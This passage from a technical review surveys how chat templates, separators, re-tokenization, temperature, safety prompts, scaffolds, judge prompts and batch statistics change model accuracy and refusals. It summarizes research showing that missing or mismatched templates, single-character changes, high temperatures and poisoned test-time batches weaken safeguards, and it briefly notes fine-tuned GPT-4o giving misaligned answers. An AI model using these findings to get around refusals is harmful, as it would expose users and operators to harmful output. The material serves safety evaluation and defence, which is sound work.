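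The worked example may explain this, because it shows the model where a question ends and what an answer looks like, so it can answer by continuing the pattern. A bare question has no such guide, and a conversation with several turns needs some way to mark who wrote what. The comparison tested neither case, so it doesn't show that a chat service can do without templates.

It also removed everything at once, whereas *The Price of Format* (2025) separates the special tokens from the layout. One version of the prompt keeps the layout but replaces the special tokens with meaningless placeholders, another keeps only plain labels for the user and the assistant, and a third contains only the instruction. The paper measures the diversity of the answers, not their accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that removing parts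 of a template can also change the results of safety tests. The next section covers refusals.

### One character between examples

The largest effects in these experiments come from ordinary punctuation. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few solved examples followed by a new question, all in one user message. They left the chat template intact and changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 characters. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The last column is the standard deviation across the 30 characters.

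| Model | Best | Worst | Gap in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing parenthesis) | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

The gap between the best and worst of 30 characters is larger than the typical difference between two characters. If the scores followed a bell curve, two characters picked at random would differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is 4.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 but scored 36 points lower with a question mark, so one character accounts for most of its gap. The gap also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, it ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points for the four open models.

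Among whitespace changes, swapping a newline for a space most closely resembles a template fault. On Banking77, which tests whether a model can learn categories of bank customers' questions from examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on which of the two characters separated the examples. On a task that requires looking up a word in a list, the same choice moved the model's accuracy between 0% and 95%. Su and colleagues found that the model's attention scores for the entry it needed were 25% higher with a newline than with a space, which suggests that the separator helps the model tell one entry from the next. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU by 14.2 points, but further training with varied separators did not help.

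Some of the lost accuracy may come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) warns that fixed scoring rules often fail when an answer departs from the expected format, and uses a second language model as the judge instead. The scores in the table are also low. Zheng and colleagues measured 68.2 on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B with normal tokenization, 16 points above Su and colleagues' best result for the same model. Su and colleagues say they chose a plain procedure that imitates ordinary users and did not aim for high scores. The separator might matter less with a more careful prompt.

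No character is reliably good or bad across uses. *Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that visibly structural markers such as "####" between sentences beat the unmarked text on every task, while common words such as "and" often did worse. But a single "#" between examples was the worst choice for Qwen2.5-7B.

The separators in these tests came from whoever wrote the prompt, not from a file in the model's folder. But templates also insert and strip whitespace, and a newline has the same effect on the network whichever software added it.

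### Re-encoding a conversation at every turn

Running an *agent*, a model that works through a task by calling tools over many turns, requires converting repeatedly between tokens and text. The server sends each reply as text or structured data to the program that runs the agent. On the next turn, that program sends back the whole conversation, and the server applies the template and tokenizes the result again. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that the model may have produced a non-canonical token sequence, so tokenizing the decoded text may not recover the original tokens.

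Decoding and re-encoding a model's answer can change its tokens, but it changes few of them. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this on 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings. On school mathematics problems, up to 5.2% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed. In all other cases, at most 0.4% did. Fewer than one token in a thousand differed in every setting. The larger models in the previous experiments kept most of their accuracy even when the whole prompt was split into different tokens, so a change this small should be negligible for an agent.

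Some conversions change the text. Dong and Qin built six cases in which software reapplied a chat template to an existing conversation, and the text changed in four. They also built nine cases in which software rewrote a tool call from structured data, and the text changed in all nine. Because they constructed these cases, the counts are not estimates of how often the text changes in use.

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) found a much larger effect in a working agent. In its tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while OpenAI reports 62%. The model's format uses special tokens to separate reasoning, tool calls and final answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the model occasionally misplaced one of these tokens. The server then returned a tool call with no contents,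 or with the stray token attached to the tool's name.

In one run, the model tried to read part of a file, but its call contained a stray marker, and the agent software rejected it because no tool had that name. The model couldn't detect the marker. It retried in the wrong channel, then ran a search instead of reading the file. Once such a marker is in the conversation, re-encoding makes the error permanent because it always turns the marker's text into several ordinary tokens rather than the single reserved token.

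With a corrected version of vLLM and automatic retries for malformed replies, the score rose to 64.64%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the earlier, lower score to the server's handling of the format, not to the weights. The repaired system still rebuilt every conversation from structured data, dropping earlier reasoning and rewriting tool calls in a slightly different form, yet it matched OpenAI's figure. Re-encoding alone therefore seems to have had little effect on the score. The lower score came from misplaced structural tokens and from software that passed them on as if they were valid.

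The researchers first noticed the problem in the server's cache. An engine saves its computation for the start of a conversation and reuses it as long as the tokens match. The reuse rate should climb toward 100% over a long task, but here it sometimes dropped to zero partway through. Operators can monitor for such drops without reading any of the model's answers.

### Matching training to production

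One remedy is to avoid tokenizing the model's own output a second time. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that keeps the original token numbers of every earlier reply and tokenizes only new messages. Developers use this method mainly in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It creates a new risk because training no longer uses the chat template that customers will use.

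Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for coding agents, warns about this gap. It says that differences as small as a missing newline or a trailing space "can lead to significant degradation in ..." after deployment. The report doesn't quantify the degradation, so the warning rests on the developer's experience. The separator experiments make the warning plausible, as do faults in releases of Mistral and Kimi K2 models, which a later section covers.

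Poolside uses an exact-match test to keep its training code consistent with its production template. The template has a setting that inserts the model's raw output unchanged into the assistant's turns. After every reply during training, the software renders the whole conversation with this setting on and checks that the result is identical to the text the model saw. Even one missing newline fails the test. Engineers can then change either one independently, because the test catches mismatches.

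Poolside calls this a guarantee that production will match training, which is a little too strong. The test compares text, so it can't detect when the same characters are split into different tokens, though the evidence above suggests that this matters least. More seriously, the special setting bypasses the step in which a production server rebuilds an assistant's turn from its parsed contents, including tool calls. That step changed the text in all nine of Dong and Qin's constructed cases. Poolside also found that the open-source parsers it started from could silently drop whatever followed a boundary token when a server sent several tokens at once.

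### Ordinary text against structural tokens

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough comparison on MMLU. Both columns concern ordinary text inside the user's message.

| Model | Points lost when the prompt is split at random | Average difference between two separators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Splitting the whole prompt into tokens at random harmed Llama more than a typical change of separator did. Changing one character between examples affected Qwen more than re-splitting every word. The two research groups used different test procedures, so only the broad contrast is informative, but it shows that altering ordinary text isn't always safe.

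The evidence better fits the rule that harm depends on whether a change blurs the boundaries between parts of the input. A newline between examples marks a boundary even though it is not a special token, and so do the words "Question" and "Answer". Using those words in training preserved tolerance as well as a full template did. Splitting text into unusual tokens leaves such boundaries in place. This rule would also explain the mathematics questions on which models did better without a template, if the worked example already marked the boundaries.

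The 22-point gap for gpt-oss-120b is the strongest case of structural damage, but much of the harm came from a parser that misread the model's output, so the gap doesn't establish how well a network copes with a damaged marker. A direct test would give the same model the same questions, tokenizing ordinary text differently in one condition and altering a turn marker in the other. None of these studies did that, so there is no reliable estimate yet of how much tolerance differs between the two changes.

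## Experiments on refusals and other safety behavior

Accuracy tests can't show whether a changed file affects refusals, so researchers run the same kind of before-and-after comparison with harmful requests and measure the share that get a harmful answer. They usually call this share the *attack success rate*, even when the experiment doesn't involve an attack. In these experiments, changing the template shifted the rate by between almost zero and about 70 percentage points. Ordinary temperature changes mainly made refusals less consistent.

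### Missing and mismatched templates

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list. They could alter the format for only five of the models, because the interfaces of the Gemini and Claude models didn't allow it. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

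| Model | Its own template | No template | Another model's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 4.6 to 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 to 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 |

Removing the template made all five models less safe. With the wrong template, the two Llama models refused almost as reliably as with their own, and Mistral 7B gave fewer harmful answers than with its own. For Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using the wrong template was about as unsafe as having no template.

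The size of the effect also depends on the scoring. The researchers also counted every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase. Without a template, 90.6% of Vicuna's answers lacked one, so at least half of its answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the judge considered harmful. Some of these were probably irrelevant text, since a model with no turn markers may continue the request instead of answering it.

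*ChatBug* presents these conditions as attacks by a user who knows the template. An operator can create the first one by accident, for example by offering a plain text-completion interface, which sends the user's text to the model without applying a chat template. The risk remains in models newer than those of 2024. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, covers 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its results on the commercial models point to safety risks in text-completion interfaces and in features that let users write the start of the model's answer.

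Much smaller template changes can also weaken refusals. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that a single-character change, not tailored to any model or request, was enough to get harmful answers from six of eight open models with about 7 billion parameters. This change is closer to an ordinary mistake than anything in *ChatBug*. Such mistakes were easy to make at the time because only four of the eight models had a paper describing the template used in training, and only five came with a template file on Hugging Face.

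A model can learn to refuse in other formats. When Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna further on examples with missing and mismatched templates, 20 passes over the data reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0% in both conditions. After five passes, the rate with another model's template was still 33.3%. The longer training also lowered Vicuna's score on a test of general helpfulness from 6.28 to 6.02. A recent model trained on many formats might therefore show much smaller effects than those in the table.

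### The markers after the user's message

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this dependence on the template. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the markers after a user's message can hold information about it. Leong and colleagues suspected that models learn to decide whether to refuse at these markers, which come just before the model's first word.

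Researchers tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens. First they recorded the model's internal values while it processed the harmless request. Then they ran the harmful request and overwrote its values with the recorded ones, either at the request or at the closing markers. Overwriting the values at the markers made the model much more likely to begin complying. The words of the harmful request were still there, but the model relied more on the summary of them stored at the markers.

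In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on newer models' internal values at the last token of the prompt, which normally belongs to the template. The classifier predicted refusals almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.992 on all seven models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven included Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. This shows that the values at that token contain information about whether the model will refuse, but not that the model needs that information to refuse. Leong and colleagues' overwriting experiment is better evidence of cause, though it covers only older models and changes internal values directly. Neither experiment measures how a misplaced newline or a missing marker affects refusals.

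### One set of weights, five templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, give the clearest comparison of templates with fixed weights. They wrote 400 direct harmful requests in categories where models often fail and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat as Meta released it, and again after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics in the ordinary chat format. Within each column of the table, only the template changes.

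| Template in use | Original model | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| plain text, minimal | 11.8% | 34.1% |
| plain text, general instructions | 16.3% | 33.5% |
| chat markers | 2.8% | 11.0% |
| chat markers and general instructions | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| chat markers and a safety prompt | under 1% | 1.1% |

The safety prompt in the last row is a paragraph, recommended by Meta, that asks the model to be helpful but safe. If an operator deleted it from the template, the fine-tuned model would give harmful answers about ten times as often. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was even more sensitive to the prompt, giving harmful answers 27.3% of the time with a minimal chat template and 0.8% with the safety prompt. Hosts do edit such prompts, as a later section describes for xAI's Grok.

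Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The original model's rise from 2.8% to 4.8% is a difference of eight requests out of 400. For GPT-3.5, adding the same general instructions instead reduced harmful answers to 9.8%.

The safety prompt also lowered the original Llama model's score on the mathematics test from 20.3% to 6.5%. An operator who judged the template by accuracy alone would have had good reason to remove it.

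### Fine-tuning in the same format

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and the template affects how much. The usual advice is to use the same template for fine-tuning and deployment. When Lyu and colleagues did this with a template that included a safety prompt, the rate of harmful answers rose from under 1% to 18.1%. They also tried fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it only in deployment, a strategy they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The rate was then 1.1%, but the mathematics score was 30.0% instead of 33.5%.

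Adding the safety prompt only in use also worked on GPT-3.5, cutting the rate from 22.8% to 4.5%. On a set of medical conversations, fine-tuning had done little damage, so there was little to prevent. Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but it was less effective when the researchers hid a harmful request at the end of a mathematics problem. The model trained with those examples still gave harmful answers to 14 of 100 such problems under the plain chat template, and to 4 with the safety prompt.

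*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* retests the idea on somewhat newer models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The researchers trained three students on 15,000 harmless instructions, formatted either with the student's chat template or as plain text. They then tested them all with the chat template. The figures are percentages of harmful answers on two benchmarks.

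| Student | Benchmark | Before | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

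The student trained with the chat template was less safe in every row than the one trained with plain text. It was also more useful, scoring about 29 on instruction-following tests against about 24. The paper attributes the harm mainly to the student's template. Its follow-up on Llama and Gemma doesn't quite support that, because the large increases with the chat template appeared only when both teacher and student used it. When the student used the chat template and the teacher used plain text, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was only 18.3%.

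These findings seem to conflict with *ChatBug*, in which departing from the training format made models less safe. The results are consistent if refusals are strongest in the format used for safety training and weakest in any format where the model has recently learned only to comply. When a developer fine-tunes in the standard chat format, both kinds of training happen in the same format. If so, the effect of swapping templates is hard to predict without knowing what each group of developers trained the model to do in each format.

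Formatting inside the user's message can have a similar effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines versions of GPT-4o that sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after being trained on insecure code. They gave such answers more often when a question's layout resembled the training data. A variant trained on insecure code meant for educational purposes showed no substantial increase with one such layout, but the GPT-4.1 version did on a question about gender roles. A safety test in the standard format could miss this behavior.

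### Temperature and the consistency of refusals

Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing sampling settings such as temperature could substantially increase harmful answers from open models, as Howard and colleagues recount. Later experiments found a smaller effect at ordinary temperatures than the 2024 result suggests.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It measured the share of requests for which all five sampled answers were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this share fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top_p or top_k made little difference. Because one unsafe answer is enough to fail a request, the share can fall even if the average answer is no less safe.

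Suppose that at a temperature of 0 a model always answers three of ten requests safely and the other seven unsafely, for a score of 30%. At a higher temperature, each answer might be safe with probability 0.9 for the three requests and 0.05 for the other seven. The chance of five safe answers in a row is then $0.9^5 = 0.59$ for each of the three and practically zero for the rest, so the score drops to 18%, even though the average share of safe answers is still about 30%. *SafeChain* reports a general decline in safety at higher temperatures, but the fall from 30% to under 20% exaggerates the change in how often a single answer is safe.

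*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently models respond to the same harmful request. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 plainly worded harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. The table shows how often the label varied among the five answers at a single temperature.

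| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, so it did not rise steadily with temperature. Larsen suspects, however, that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. The pattern is also consistent with the earlier softmax example, because a higher temperature makes unlikely refusals more probable too.

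The unstable requests were mostly borderline. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% had unstable labels in tests of Llama 3.1 8B, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. If the default temperature changes from 0.7 to 1.0, an operator would probably not notice any difference on the clearest requests. But a user who resends a borderline request several times is more likely to get an answer.

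Some labels changed even at a temperature of 0. Larsen attributes this to tiny numerical differences between runs on the same hardware and to inconsistent judging. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5 7B came from the judge alone.

### Preserving refusals at high temperatures

Refusals become less common at much higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues tested their seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless requests, using filters that keep the text coherent. They recorded which requests each model refused at a temperature of 0, then sampled ten answers to each of those requests at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the original refusals persisted. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model and benchmark, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

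If each sampled answer independently had an 8.1% chance of losing the refusal, about 57% of requests would lose it at least once in ten tries. The observed shares are lower, which suggests that the losses cluster on certain requests, as in Larsen's experiment. Incoherent answers may account for part of the difference.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably more stable. On the largest of the three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.7% of its refusals, Qwen3.5-9B kept 93.0% and Qwen3.8-27B kept only 84.0%. The count includes harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so not every lost refusal makes the model less safe.

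To preserve refusals, Howard and colleagues have the engine begin each answer at a temperature of 0 and compare its opening words with a list of known refusals. If they match one, the engine finishes that answer and returns it. Otherwise it discards the answer and starts again at the high temperature. A few words are usually enough to decide. On one benchmark, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful requests began with the same four words.

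The method raised the share of surviving refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It increased the typical response time for other requests by 2% to 4%, and at least 98.1% of the requests the model had not refused still got ordinary high-temperature answers. It can't help with a request the model already answers at temperature 0. It also depends on a list of refusal phrases for each model, which is another stored file that can be wrong or out of date.

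### Turning reasoning on or off

Many models can answer with or without written reasoning, and software can switch the reasoning off by starting the answer with an empty reasoning section. A template can insert the empty section, so changing the template's default could affect safety. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both modes in three DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With the same weights, the models were much less safe with reasoning on, failing to refuse 54% to 64% of the harmful requests in one set.

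Jiang and colleagues also found in *SafeChain* that an empty reasoning section made DeepSeek-R1 models safer. But forcing the models to reason for longer than usual helped as well, so safety doesn't simply increase as reasoning gets shorter. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* credits reasoning for the strong results of its three safest models, which include both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. However, it compares models with different weights and training, so it doesn't show what the switch would do to any one of them. An operator would have to test both settings on the specific model.

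### Wrapper code and answer format

A *scaffold* is software that wraps a model in extra prompts, tools or repeated calls. The prompts stored in it are non-weight artifacts, like any instructions a host inserts, but its code is not. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models through their developers' interfaces, directly and inside three scaffolds. The 60,112 scored answers covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals of harmless requests. The study did not cover refusals of harmful requests. Gringras registered the main design publicly before collecting the data, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

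One scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, and another uses several cooperating agents. Each lowered the overall share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, *map-reduce*, splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points. Gringras converts this into a *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine. Dividing 1 by 0.073 gives 13.7, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This figure applies only to map-reduce and this mix of tests.

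The average combines opposite effects in different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

Part of the cause was that map-reduce changed the questions. Many were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a task. The copies therefore answered an open-ended question, and the final step had to turn their answers back into a choice. In a separate experiment with 4,400 answers, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a scaffold that kept each question whole.

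| Question format | Asked directly | Through a scaffold that kept the question whole |
|---|---|---|
| multiple choice | 772 of 1,100 | 772 of 1,100 |
| open-ended | 843 of 1,100 | 837 of 1,100 |

The scaffold made almost no difference, while the format changed the total by about 6 points. On individual benchmarks, the effect of format ranged from an insignificant 1 point to almost 20. These results don't show how many of map-reduce's 7.3 points came from format. Scores were higher overall on open-ended questions, so losing the options can't by itself explain a lower score. Some of the drop presumably came from converting the open-ended answers back into choices. Gringras also scored the two formats differently, extracting the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and using a judge model for open-ended ones, so the gap between them reflects the whole test procedure.

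### When the judge's instructions change

Almost all these results rely on a model to decide which answers are harmful, and its instructions are another piece of stored text. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that range came from simple rewording. For GPT-4.1, the share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%.

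The disagreement was mainly about copyright, where Larsen found the least stable labels. Rewording the instructions changed the rate of harmful answers by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 for any other category. Models with similar scores often swapped ranks, but the safest and least safe models kept theirs. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate. In *SafeChain*, which had human labels, Llama Guard matched them on 88% of answers and searching for refusal phrases matched them on 70%.

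A judge's bias distorts a comparison between two templates less than it distorts a single score, because much of the bias affects both templates equally. The bias doesn't cancel completely if the template also changes the style of the answers. Zhang cites earlier work in which small style changes raised a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. An effect of that size is too small to explain Llama 3's rise from 0% to 50% without its template, but it could explain the 6-point difference between Qwen2.5's two training formats on SORRY-Bench. Confirming that difference would take human ratings of both sets of answers.

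## Normalization statistics in vision and robot models

Scoring is simpler for models that label photographs or move robot arms, because a label is right or wrong and an observer can see whether the arm hung a cup on its hook. These models have no chat template, but many need stored means, standard deviations or percentiles, and a wrong value still produces a well-formed label or movement.

### Input scaling

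An image file usually records each color of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software divides this number by 255 to get a value $x$ between 0 and 1, then applies the scaling formula $(x-\mu)/\sigma$.

*Optimized Culprit Identification Using Mobilenet and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), which uses the small image network MobileNet, defines $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset. Developers usually compute one pair for each of the three colors and store the six numbers in the preprocessing file or in an app's code.

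A common mean and standard deviation for red are 0.485 and 0.229, which come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A pixel of 0.5 becomes $(0.5-0.485)/0.229 = 0.066$. If the app doesn't divide by 255 first, the same pixel enters the formula as 127.5 and becomes about 555. Correctly scaled red values lie between about −2.1 and 2.2, so the network receives a red value about 250 times larger than any it was trained on.

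Other mistakes are less extreme. Some networks expect pixel values from −1 to 1. If an app scales them to between 0 and 1 instead, black becomes 0, which meant medium gray in training, and the whole image has half its normal contrast.

Mismatches like this can arise when a developer moves a network from its training code to a phone and has to rewrite the preprocessing. *ML-EXray* (2021) introduced one preprocessing error at a time into several image classifiers. A different resizing method lowered accuracy the least, followed by the wrong order of color channels. Wrongly scaled pixel values lowered it by up to 20%, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21% to 39%, although most of the networks had trained on randomly rotated and flipped images.

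*Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) also reports that channel order and scaling affect accuracy much more than resizing does. All the models it covers use the formula above, but with different constants, so code that works for one model can be wrong for another. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that the order of operations matters too. With a mean and deviation of 127.5, a pixel of 200 should become 0.57, but software that divides in whole numbers and converts to decimals afterward gets 0. In the same tests, not cropping images to their center changed accuracy by 1.45% to 7.5%.

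These measurements are from 2020 and 2021. Larger networks may tolerate the milder errors better, but probably no network would work properly with an input of 555.

### Running averages in batch normalization

A batch normalization layer applies a similar formula inside the network. A *batch* is a group of images that the network processes together, and a *channel* is one of the features that a layer computes, such as the strength of vertical edges. If a channel has the value $h$ for some image, the layer computes

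$$z = \frac{h-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma z + \beta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the epsilon constant. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so they are weights. The layer takes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from the current batch during training and from its running averages afterward. With the usual setting in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, each training batch updates the running mean like this:

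$$\bar\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar\mu + 0.1\,\mu_c.$$

The running averages describe the training images. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) points out that these averages may no longer be representative when a deployed model receives a different kind of image.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and fog lowers its average to 1. The channel's normalized value $z$ is then 0 for a typical clear image but $-1$ for a typical foggy one, whatever the image shows. Many channels shift like this at once, and the later layers were not trained on such values. Recomputing the mean from foggy images moves the typical value back to 0 without changing any weights.

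Several groups tested this repair in 2020. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* proposed using each batch's own statistics after deployment, as in training. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of ResNet50, a standard image network, for ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with the same learned weights. For models already hardened against such damage, it rose from 58.1% to 63.3%. A small sample, such as 32 images, was enough for a large improvement.

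With fewer images, the new estimates become unreliable. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore blends the old mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ new images:

$$\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

The training statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. If $N$ is 16, four new images get a weight of 20% and 64 get a weight of 80%.

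*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a much larger effect on easier pictures, using CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged versions of tiny images in ten classes. Re-estimating the statistics raised worst-case accuracy from 27.08% to 63.73%. TENT, which also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ while the model is in use, reached 66.96%, so re-estimating the statistics accounted for more than nine-tenths of TENT's gain.

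The same comparison shows that a classifier performs worse with the wrong statistics. An engineer who repaired a classifier this way and later restored an old copy of the averages would lose the improvement without any warning from the program. A developer can also accidentally leave a PyTorch network in training mode, in which it uses batch statistics and overwrites the stored averages as it runs.

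### Small, uneven and manipulated batches

The mean of $n$ independent values has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 18% of a standard deviation for 32 images and 4% for 512. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images with six kinds of damage at two severities. Accuracy with re-estimation rose with each increase in batch size in all 12 cases. Accuracy with TENT did so in only five, and in the other seven it peaked at 128 images and then fell slightly.

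In the extreme case of a batch of one, if a channel has a single value per image, the mean equals that value, so $z$ is 0 for every image and the layer passes on no information. Layers that average over many positions in an image avoid this, but they still remove each channel's mean for that image.

Larger batches can also produce misleading statistics. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that earlier methods relied on: all the images have the same kind of damage, they arrive in batches, and the classes appear in equal proportions. A wildlife camera that films deer for an hour violates the third condition. The batch mean then includes features that deer share, so subtracting it removes some of the evidence that the animal is a deer. A batch of half foggy and half noisy images violates the first condition, and its mean doesn't fit either kind of image.

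Shared statistics also let one person's images affect another's results. Suppose 31 images give a channel values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone adds an image with a value of 10. The mean rises to 0.31 and the standard deviation doubles to 2.0, so the layer halves the differences among the other 31 images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attacker who adjusts a few images until the shared mean and variance push other images, which carry a chosen trigger, toward a chosen label. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarizes earlier studies that found a few malicious images could substantially lower accuracy for the rest.

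*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that one defense, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with statistics based on the median. In the example, the outlier would barely move the median. Stored averages avoid the problem because the other images in the batch don't affect an image's result. But stored averages can become outdated, so an operator has to weigh that risk against the risk of bad batches.

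### Why most language models don't have this problem

Most language models use layer normalization or a simpler version called RMSNorm. Both compute their statistics afresh for each token, in training and in use. If a token has the values $h_1, \dots, h_d$ at some layer, RMSNorm computes

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

The factors $g_i$ are learned weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant in config.json. The formula uses no stored mean or variance, so there is none to go out of date or be loaded from the wrong file. If every value for a token doubles, the square root also doubles and the output hardly changes. The formula also uses no values from other tokens or other users' requests.

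Image models can use layer normalization too. *Adapt in the Wild* compared models that use batch normalization with models that use either layer normalization or group normalization, which takes its statistics from parts of a single image. The layer and group normalization models were more stable and failed less often when adapted to small, mixed or uneven batches.

The protection covers only the layers inside the network. A language model that accepts images still needs its image inputs scaled correctly, and one that controls a robot needs stored statistics to convert its output into movement.

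### From network output to movement

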